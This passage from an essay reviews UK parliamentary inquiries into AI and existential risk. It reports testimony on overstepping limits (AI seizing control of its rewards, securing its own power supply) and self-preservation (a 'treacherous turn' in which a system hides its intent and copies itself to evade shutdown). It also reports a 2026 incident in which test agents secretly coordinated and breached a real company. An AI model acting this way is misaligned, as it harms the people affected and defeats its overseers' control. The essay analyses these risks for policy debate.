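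Cave said the assessment covered two digital risks, cyberattacks and disinformation, but he did not want to add AI as a third. He thought AI was a general technology, more like steam or electricity than a flood. A committee on steam engines 200 years earlier, he said, might have worried about explosions and hands caught in gears, and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of communism and fascism. He suggested planners first list the outcomes they want to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and then ask how AI and other technologies make each one more likely.

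This method would catch combinations that a list of separate hazards misses. Cave asked the peers to imagine what Trumpism, already fuelled by online disinformation, might become if driverless lorries replaced a few million drivers. But the comparison with steam leaves out Nick Bostrom's worry that a machine might resist being shut down. Steam engines changed society enormously, but they could not do that. Cave's method could cover the loss of control over a machine, but he did not mention that outcome.

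Beard criticised the assessment for looking only at the immediate future. He said people needed to act on technological risks now, even though they would not fully develop for years. His centre had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions, without considering how they would interact with whatever else existed 10, 20 or 30 years later, when they would still be in service.

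Beard reminded the peers that they had invited "an existential risk expert", but nobody asked him how AI might threaten human existence. Only John Thornhill, a Financial Times journalist, raised the subject directly, in an answer about public education. He said that AI experts were far from unanimous, and that Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were at opposite ends of the spectrum on existential risk. No peer asked what either man believed. Rees asked whether AI would worsen the problem of cyberattacks.

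Thornhill had also been trying out GPT-3, which he called "quite phenomenal" at producing plausible text, though he worried that it would multiply disinformation. Clement-Jones therefore heard about GPT-3 only weeks after the follow-up report, which had not mentioned it.

The existential risk centre also submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, in which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues described a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 10% of humanity or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million people. An existential catastrophe has, by definition, never happened, so planners cannot estimate the risk from past cases as they can with floods. Avin and his co-authors asked the committee to make sure that the Government's process could handle both kinds of risk.

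They gave AI as one example alongside biotechnology, climate change and nuclear weapons. Their most specific proposal on AI was that Britain should take an early lead on international limits to its military use, especially where it might affect nuclear forces. They did not explain how a system with a badly chosen goal might escape its makers' control. The committee's own report, in December 2021, was mostly about how government should organise itself, and proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer.

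### The Commons hearing of January 2023

On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of a new inquiry into the governance of AI. Among those present, Graham Stringer and Carol Monaghan had been members of the committee during its 2016 inquiry, and Stephen Metcalfe had become its chair shortly after it reported. Greg Clark, the new chair, had promised a leadership council for robotics when he was science minister, but it was never set up.

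Clark had asked ChatGPT to write three questions for a select committee inquiry into regulating AI. It produced one on ethics and transparency, one on jobs and the economy, and one on balancing innovation against public protection, but none on losing control of the technology. He noticed an "uncanny resemblance" to the questions his committee was planning to ask.

The first witnesses were Michael Osborne, who had told MPs in 2016 that general AI was "a very distant prospect", and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. When Dawn Butler asked about bias, Osborne told a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Before long it was rescuing a child every other day, and an investigation found that the dog was patrolling the banks and pushing children in. Osborne said that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want", and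 his story explains this alignment problem better than the evidence MPs heard in 2016.

Tracey Crouch asked Cohen what risks AI posed to people who used or encountered it. He replied that superhuman AI, meaning a system better than people at almost any task, carried a different class of risk, because "it could kill everyone".

Cohen said that engineers train some systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, much as an owner trains a dog with treats. The dog obeys to get the treats, but if it finds the cupboard where the owner keeps them, it can help itself. A bear would probably take the whole bag by force. Likewise, he said, a system too weak to interfere with its own rewards has to do what people want, while a much more capable one would do best by seizing control of the rewards. It would then put as much energy as it could into keeping that control, leaving none for people.

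This problem differs slightly from the one in Bostrom's example of the AI that turns its sponsor into a grinning idiot, where the makers chose the wrong goal. In Cohen's argument, the makers might choose the right thing to reward and still fail, because the system can get the reward without earning it.

The argument assumes that the system comes to pursue the reward itself. A dog trained with treats may just learn to sit when told, and never think about the cupboard. An AI might also acquire habits that its training happened to reward, without planning to capture the source of the reward. Cohen's scenario also requires the system to plan far ahead and to be able to defeat everybody who tries to stop it. He said that it did not apply to all AI. He thought that a program that only predicts things would not behave like this, and that one that imitates a person would be no more likely to take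 over the world than that person.

Metcalfe brought up *The Terminator* and asked whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen said that they certainly could with the systems of 2023, but that a system much cleverer than people would presumably avoid arousing suspicion while they could still switch it off, and might copy itself to another computer that nobody knew about. This was Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an idea that had not come up at the MPs' hearings in 2016 or the peers' hearings in 2017.

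Metcalfe called it "an unrealistic scenario" and did not say why. He asked whether repeatability, or consistent results from the same system, could make up for not being able to see how it worked. Cohen thought this could help in some settings, but that testing a system would not reveal much about whether it would do something catastrophic. If he was right that a dangerous system would behave well until it could safely misbehave, it would also give consistent results until then.

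Aaron Bell compared the fear with the idea that CERN's particle accelerator might accidentally end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at both fears, and that only the one about AI remained. That was true of some academics, but others had looked closely at AI and were not worried. Physicists also had much better evidence about CERN, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without ending the universe, while there is no comparable record for machines more capable than people.

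The closest thing to such a record may be what people have done to other species. Osborne thought the bleak scenario was realistic for this reason. He said that if engineers built a machine with whatever had let humans transform the earth, it would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. The comparison supports the view that greater ability can endanger those who lack it. It is weaker evidence about motive, because humans, unlike machines, were not designed to serve anyone.

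Neither witness claimed to know when any of this might happen. Osborne said that AI at least as capable as people might arrive this century, but not immediately. Cohen saw a small chance of something like his scenario within five years, but said it might not come for another 60. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Osborne, by contrast, noted that in 2016 a pioneer of deep learning had wrongly predicted that radiologists would be out of work within six years. He also said that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with scissors and a sticking plaster, which he thought almost any child could do.

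Cohen wanted governments to ban systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. Regulators would then not have to define AI, which Osborne doubted anyone could do, or inspect the inner workings of systems that nobody understands. Bell asked how such a rule could work when it would have to be global and no country would be obliged to obey it. Cohen imagined a button on Mars that was supposed to bring geopolitical dominance but would actually kill everyone. If everybody understood this, he said, nobody would race to reach it.

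The example works only if all the governments agree about what the button does. A government that thought there was a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of dominance might still send a rocket, particularly if it expected a rival to do so. Osborne told the committee that a "massive AI arms race" was already under way between the United States and China and between technology companies. He said Google had announced it was willing to accept more risk when releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI. He hoped governments might eventually see the danger of advanced AI as comparable to that of nuclear weapons, which they had regulated fairly well for several decades.

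Katherine Fletcher asked whether regulators could make AI systems understand that they depended on people for electricity and maintenance, and were therefore "beholden to a higher master". Cohen said a sufficiently advanced system would begin to worry about power failures anyway, but he was less confident that anyone could write such a rule. The rule might even do harm, because a system that knew it needed electricity would have a reason to secure its own supply.

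Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said, so for the first time the committee heard from two witnesses who thought extinction was a serious possibility. The committee later became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges that AI governance had to meet, with the "existential challenge" last. In 2016 the MPs had not listed the subject.

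### The Lords report on language models

By the time peers next reported on AI, ministers had become much more interested in its extreme risks. They had created an AI Safety Institute to study and test the most advanced systems. In late 2023 they held an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. In 2018 the Lords had also asked for a summit, but they wanted it to agree on ethical norms.

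The Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the Government had now gone too far. The committee had begun an inquiry in July 2023 into large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. According to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry covered what needed to happen over the next one to three years. None of the committee's 13 members had served on the AI committee of 2017–18, but its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, whose evidence the earlier committee had relied on when it set general AI aside.

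Unlike the 2016 and 2018 reports, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) has a separate section on existential risk. It describes how governments and companies might gradually build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain an economic, political or military advantage. People could then lose control without a conscious robot or a sudden rebellion, either because they hand over more and more decisions to machines they do not understand or because the machines pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

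Phil Blunsom of Cohere, a company that makes language models, told the committee that he did not see a strong existential risk from them. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those a system would need to pose such a risk. Stuart Russell said that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which a machine would probably need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve this problem. The peers also cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which gave a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035.

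From this they concluded that the chance of an existential catastrophe was remote but not zero. They considered it "almost certain" that no such catastrophe would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would happen within ten.

The three-year judgment seems well founded, since even Russell thought existing systems lacked an essential ability. The ten-year judgment is harder to assess. It doesn't contradict the surveys, because human-level AI might arrive without causing a catastrophe. But the committee gave no figures, and "highly likely" is surprisingly weak wording for human survival. On the standard scale British intelligence analysts use, it means roughly 80% to 90%, which would leave at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe within a decade. The committee cannot have meant that, since it also called the chance remote. But a minister could not tell from its wording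 whether it meant one in 50 or one in 50,000.

The peers hoped that concern about existential risk would decline "as our understanding of this technology grows". Better understanding could just as easily increase that concern. They accepted that the Government had a duty to monitor every possibility, as long as this did not distract it from opportunities and smaller, more immediate risks.

The committee was more dismissive in its summary, where it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". It had not used that word in the section itself, where it described the subject as highly disputed. The 2018 committee had also made its firmest remark about superintelligence in the summary, the part that ministers and journalists are most likely to read.

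The committee was more worried about what it called catastrophic risk. It set the threshold at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage, far below the 10 million deaths the Cambridge researchers had used. Its examples included terrorists using a model to help make a biological weapon, and a model failing suddenly while connected to the power or water supply. It also described language models acting as agents that move around the internet semi-autonomously, making payments and improving themselves. Research suggested such agents did not yet exist, but work on their components was under way. They would blur the distinction Cohen had drawn for MPs between systems that predict and systems that plan, because a program that predicts text would be doing the planning.

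The Government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed that such disasters, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said that aircraft engineers design software so that they can find a fault quickly, which he did not believe was possible yet for language models. Russell complained that developers were trying "to make AI systems safe as opposed to trying to make safe AI systems". He noted that nuclear operators must show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which makers of language models could not do.

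The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that catastrophes on this scale were unlikely within three years but that nobody could rule them out. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how engineering developments could lead to one and what the warning signs would be. It also called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, and thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be naïve.

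These proposals would also help quite a lot with existential risk, because a test that detects a model secretly copying itself is useful whether the result might be 1,000 deaths or eight billion. They do not fit well with the committee's confidence about the next ten years. The committee had found that there were no warning signs for "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities", so it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of noticing such an escalation in time.

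### The debate of November 2024

The Government replied to the report on 2 May 2024, three months after publication. Labour won the general election that July, and peers did not debate the report until 21 November. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) shows that most speakers discussed copyright, computing power and economic growth. Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the committee, said the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities.

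Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not been on the committee, objected to its treatment of existential risk. He said that tight international regulation might limit the misuse of AI, but he saw no obvious answer to the danger that people would lose control of the technology itself. The committee had given this danger seven paragraphs out of 259 and then hoped that the concern would decline, and he was "not happy to rely on hope". He added that an assurance about the next three years was not much comfort to anyone who expected to live longer than that.

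Strasburger left out the committee's judgment about the next ten years, which makes its position sound weaker than it was. But his main argument did not depend on timing. He said that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe, so even a very low probability justifies precautions. He quoted Rees, who had compared such precautions to fire insurance on a house. The comparison is good but incomplete, because homeowners decide how much to pay for insurance partly by how often houses burn down. Strasburger did not say how extensive the precautions should be or what they would involve.

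Strasburger also described a conversation in the House with Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had left Google to warn about AI and had just won a Nobel prize. When he asked Hinton for the good news, Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76".

Two Labour peers shared some of his concern. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, said that AI could pose a risk of extinction and asked whether the Government would put guard-rails around its development, as it does in medicine. Lord Griffiths, a member throughout, said he had disagreed when Wooldridge urged the committee at the outset to concentrate on the positive side of AI. He had known Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the atomic bomb when he learned that Germany was no longer developing one. Griffiths thought Parliament needed to hear from scientists like Rotblat, who understood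 a technology from the inside and could warn others about it.

Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former chief scientific adviser, directly addressed the question of extinction, which no minister had done in the 2018 debate. He said experts hotly disputed it. Yann LeCun of Meta thought the fear "preposterously ridiculous", while Hinton wanted people to confront the danger. Vallance presented Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as holding a balanced view between the two. The Government had set up a team to monitor the risks of AI, he said, and in the long term its work had to include assessing whether "autonomous harm" would emerge and how soon.

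Monitoring the risk did not answer Strasburger's question, which was what the Government was doing to reduce it. But Vallance also committed the Government to new binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models, "as we move towards the potential of true artificial general intelligence". The law would be aimed at the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", and would give the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. Eight years earlier, in 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt had asked MPs for the same kind of rules, ones that did not assume AI would stay as it was.

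What the law would require was less clear. The committee had asked for mandatory safety tests, but Vallance said the voluntary arrangement, in which companies gave the institute access to their models, was correct. Baroness Healy, a committee member, understood that the bill would make companies' existing agreements with the Government legally binding. That would stop a company from abandoning its promises, as Google had done with DeepMind's health business in 2018, but would not require any company to make further commitments.

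According to Hansard, the Secretary of State had said earlier that month that he would introduce the legislation in 2025. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, who sat on the 2017–18 committee, was still calling for an AI bill. That September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Both wanted a much broader law than the one Vallance had offered, which would have applied only to a few companies and their most powerful systems.

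## The reasons for setting existential risk aside, tested

The committees never set out a full argument for leaving existential risk aside. The peers came closest in 2018, when they wrote that there had been little to no progress towards general AI and that the real risks were more mundane. Witnesses to the two inquiries added that many researchers were doubtful, that the subject distracted from present harms, and that it belonged in films. Members may also have thought that no policy followed from the risk, or that it fell outside the terms of reference, but these are guesses.

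### General AI was a long way off

The history of AI research supported the sceptics. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began the first chapter of its report with the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in machine intelligence in two months. The committee also commissioned a doctoral student, Angélica Agredo Montealegre, to research earlier government policy. In her appendix to the report, she calls Sir James Lighthill's pessimism of 1973 "arguably prescient". Nobody built a general-purpose system in the twentieth century, and translation and speech recognition, which researchers had pursued since the 1960s, were only just producing results. Since those technologies took fifty years, a committee with nine months could reasonably leave general AI to its successors.

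"A long way off" is a poor summary of a forecast that covers many possible dates. The forecast Owen Cotton-Barratt gave MPs had a median date in the 2040s, but also allowed perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. Planning only for the median date overlooks that earlier chance, which is about 1.05% a year if the yearly chance r is constant, since (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9.

The constant rate is a simplification. If it had continued after the 2020s, the chance of general AI having arrived would not have reached 50% until about 2086. For it to reach 50% by 2045, the yearly chance must rise to nearly 4% from 2030. The experts therefore thought general AI was more likely to come later. The sceptics were right about that, and were wrong only if they treated the earlier dates as impossible.

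Witnesses were willing to plan years ahead for other technologies. Philip Nelson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that fully autonomous cars were "some years down the line", but that people needed to start thinking now about how to regulate them.

### From general AI to catastrophe

That 1% a year is the chance that general AI is developed. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires at least two more probabilities: that people lose control of the technology once it exists, and that this loss of control kills everyone or is permanent.

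If somebody puts the first at one in ten and the second at one in two, the 10% chance of general AI becomes a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, or one in 200. Somebody who puts them at one in 100 and one in ten gets one in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out disasters caused by less general systems. But two people who agree about when general AI will arrive can still differ fiftyfold in their estimates of the danger.

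A one in 10,000 chance of disaster may be too high to ignore. Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had sent evidence to the MPs in 2016, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation is far safer. From about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, Price estimates roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species. Both illustrations above far exceed that limit.

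The comparison is rough because a flight is a natural unit and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for AI. The principle also covers when to look into a danger, but not how much to spend on it. If the threshold is low enough, any imaginable catastrophe will meet it, and a committee cannot investigate them all. For new risks, Price himself advises listening to the experts, as far as they can be identified.

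### What AI researchers thought

Agredo Montealegre wrote that many people in the field still did not consider a general-purpose system "a feasible goal". Christopher Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, told visiting peers that AI was overhyped, although he thought software development was being transformed. These doubters knew how the systems worked, whereas the best-known pessimists were a physicist and a philosopher.

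The peers had also heard a quite different view from DeepMind, which they visited in September 2017, a month before the first hearing. The company told them that it meant to develop "the world's first general purpose learning machine". According to the note of the visit, nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence printed the note in an appendix, but cited only Michael Wooldridge when it wrote about progress towards general AI. Yet the peers knew that some of the leading researchers in their own country considered the goal worth pursuing, even though DeepMind's ambition was not evidence of progress and the company had good commercial reasons to sound ambitious.

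Researchers can also think that general AI is both remote and dangerous. Michael Osborne called it a very distant prospect in 2016, and in 2023 he told MPs that a bleak outcome was realistic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The median answer to one question gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Most of the people invited did not reply, and expertise in building AI does not imply expertise in forecasting disasters. Even so, a committee could not fairly say that the field dismissed the risk.

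Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas to explain who should bear the burden of proof when experts disagree. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would be worse. Price concludes that scientists who want to set existential risk aside need to be far more certain than those who want to keep it under discussion.

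That depends on how much harm the false alarm does. A healthy patient spends an unnecessary night in hospital, but a country that banned a useful technology out of mistaken fear might lose new medicines, and some people would die without them. Price's argument therefore supports research and monitoring much better than it supports a ban.

### Forecasts and abilities in 2026

Later forecasts are hard to compare with the figures MPs heard, because the forecasters had different things in mind.

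| Forecast | What has to exist | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys described to MPs, 2016 | Human-level AI in almost all domains | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
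| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A first general AI system, which must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The experts' dates have hardly moved since 2016, but ten years have passed, so a wait of about thirty years has become one of about twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a little more cautious than the table suggests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would consider general AI to exist by 2100. Half of that is a 40% chance by 2050, so even odds come some time after 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website,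 forecasts from about 1,900 people gave a much earlier date of 2032.

None of these dates is very reliable. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median answer moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two outcomes are nearly the same. The early end of the forecasts is more consistent. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, close to what Cotton-Barratt had told MPs.

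Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the 2018 inquiry, has become more worried. In *Superintelligent AI*, a January 2026 House of Lords debate on an international moratorium, he said he was still optimistic about AI's potential but "increasingly alarmed" about its trajectory, particularly in defence. He said many experts predicted superintelligence within five to ten years. Some do, but many others in the institute's panel expect even general AI to take longer.

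The systems' abilities have changed more than the forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of task that a system can complete in half its attempts, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, was 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, where answers are easy to check. Research is harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

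The systems of 2026 are no longer narrow in the sense the peers used in 2018, though they cannot yet reliably replace a scientist. The peers wrote two years before GPT-3 and accurately described the systems they had seen, but they were wrong to rely on that description to decide what might come next.

### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured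 tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

This has something in common with the warning Michael Cohen gave MPs in 2023 that a capable system might go after the source of its rewards instead of earning them. It also shows a limit of the "kill switch" the MPs had mentioned in 2016. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, so it was too late for a kill switch to stop it.

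However, these agents were taking hacking tests, so their makers had asked them to hack, though not to attack those targets. Studying a scorer is also far less serious than taking power over people, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew. The incidents are fairly good evidence that companies can lose control of capable agents for a while, but much weaker evidence that such a loss would be permanent or fatal. The probability of that is the final one needed to estimate the risk.

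### Whether it distracts from present harms

Ministers have limited time, and the more they spend on extinction, the less they have for problems such as biased hiring software. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* made this complaint in an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price reports that the editors also thought talk of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. In 2024 the Lords who studied language models took a milder view, saying that existential concerns "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities", according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

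Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied to this sort of argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), pointing out that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones. For example, if hospitals come to depend on software that nobody can inspect, regulators will find it much harder to demand inspection once the software is more powerful. Both had contributed to the Cambridge evidence for the peers, which included Beard's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

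*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several distinctions. People may disagree about whether to study current or future systems, immediate or lasting effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and ordinary or extreme harms. The peers, for example, were willing to consider future systems, since their report accepted a forecast of AI cyberattacks when nobody had yet seen one, but they avoided a danger that was both speculative and extreme.

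Most of these writers worked at institutes in Cambridge that study long-term risk, and had an interest in showing that their subject did not harm other fields. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present effects or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. Readers remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

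The experiments measured what people worry about, and departmental budgets may work differently. Parliament's record offers some evidence. The 2018 committee gave superintelligence only a few sentences and devoted nearly all its effort to present harms, yet ministers put off nine of its recommendations for more than two years. Superintelligence can hardly have distracted them, since they never mentioned it in their reply. After 2023 ministers gave a lot of attention to extreme risks, and some peers thought other work suffered, but this is harder to judge because nobody has shown what ministers would otherwise have done.

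### The association with science fiction

A sensible version of this objection is that a vivid film can make an event seem more likely than it is and direct attention to the wrong danger, such as a robot that hates people. The chair of the 2016 hearing thought some of the public's misunderstanding came from *Captain America: Civil War*. A committee that wanted ministers to take it seriously had good reason to avoid any association with such films.

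The objection describes how people come to hold a belief, but it does not show that the belief is false. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence itself wrote that AI had "moved out of the realms of science fiction and into our everyday lives". The idea of self-improving machines did not come from the cinema either. The Dartmouth organisers listed it among their aims in 1955, in the passage that opens the committee's first chapter.

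Tania Mathias compared real systems with films in a remark about *Star Wars*, quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. That comparison also sets the wrong standard, because AI systems can do harm without bodies, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Ridicule probably did more than argument to keep existential risk out of the inquiries. Before speaking about the subject in November 2024, Lord Strasburger still felt he had to ask other peers not to conclude he was "off with the fairies", according to Hansard. He then directed them to a paragraph in their committee's report.

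### Whether any policy followed

The most persuasive reason for setting existential risk aside may have been that the committees had little to recommend about it, though neither gave this as a reason. Select committees exist to make recommendations, but Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that it was too early to settle the long-term questions, and Nick Bostrom had told peers that he was not proposing a law. Nick Jennings thought regulation should apply to the uses of AI and not to its "foundational principles", because a driverless car and a phone that recognises speech carry very different risks. At DeepMind, the peers heard that premature regulation could hold back research.

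All of this counts against early restrictions. A ban on long-term planning systems, which Cohen later proposed, would have made little sense in 2016, when nobody could have said exactly what to ban. But several of the other ideas put to the committees would have cost very little.

Witnesses who disagreed about general AI agreed that nobody knew how to verify a system that learns. Nelson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the research councils had between £30 million and £40 million invested in robotics and autonomous systems, and had spent about £500,000 on just the network connecting the main centres. He wanted hundreds of millions more for research hubs, a sum Rob Buckingham called "peanuts". A £5 million programme on verifying and controlling learning systems would have been a small addition, and would have been useful even if general AI never arrived.

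Cotton-Barratt's advice on legislation would have cost even less to follow. Parliament could have attached a review clause to each new rule on AI, requiring regulators to check every few years whether it still worked for more capable systems. A standing commission would have needed staff, but the Government soon created three AI bodies anyway, and could have asked one of them to report each year on progress towards general AI for the price of a few salaries. The peers could also have added a few words to their recommendation on research grants to make applicants consider accidents as well as misuse.

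A small group of public researchers who already knew the subject would probably have made it easier for the Government to set up the AI Safety Institute, which it had to build from scratch in 2023. Some of their earlier work might have been useless by then, because researchers in 2016 did not know that language models would become the leading technology. Price observes that no institution yet has the job of assessing this kind of risk, so the responsibility falls on whichever respected bodies can influence the discussion. He was thinking of scientific academies and journals, but a select committee fits the description just as well.

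### The terms of reference

Committees have to keep to their subject because witnesses prepare for the published questions, and a report that goes beyond them is unfair to those who answered. This was enough to justify setting existential risk aside in the 2020 follow-up.

This reason is much weaker for the two full inquiries. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that it had taken "a broad focus", which included "prospective problems, and adverse consequences, that may require prevention". That clearly covers loss of control. Price submitted his written evidence of 2016, which he called "the Long View", explicitly in answer to the fourth of the committee's published questions, on social, legal and ethical issues, and the MPs accepted and cited it. The peers had even less excuse, since they had asked about risks directly.

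Committees also interpret their remits broadly when they want to. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has no special responsibility for computer science, but when it questioned Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, the session began with Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would "take off on its own", and members wondered what this would mean for the human race.

### Those who think the priorities were right

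Some well-informed people have defended the committees' choices, including Rees (2018), who takes existential risk very seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, he called the peers' report "timely and balanced", although it had set aside the main subject of his Cambridge centre. Speakers in such debates are normally polite, however, so his praise may partly reflect courtesy.

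Baroness Stowell, who chaired the 2024 inquiry into language models, was firmer. LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* quotes her warning that Britain must not miss opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". In September 2026, according to *Alliancy*, Yann LeCun still thought language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, much recent progress is less relevant to general AI than it seems, and the peers' scepticism may have remained correct for longer than the forecasts suggest.

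The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, however good the tools become. They think governments would therefore have time to respond, and should make society more resilient instead of planning for superintelligence. The peers also compared AI with electricity, and most of their recommendations, such as better-funded regulators, retraining and protection against data sabotage, fit this view well. But slow adoption mainly protects people from systems that someone has to choose to use, and Hugging Face had not chosen to let OpenAI's agents in.

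Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existential risk should be a low priority, an inquiry can still include it. The MPs of 2023 listed it last of twelve challenges without neglecting the other eleven.
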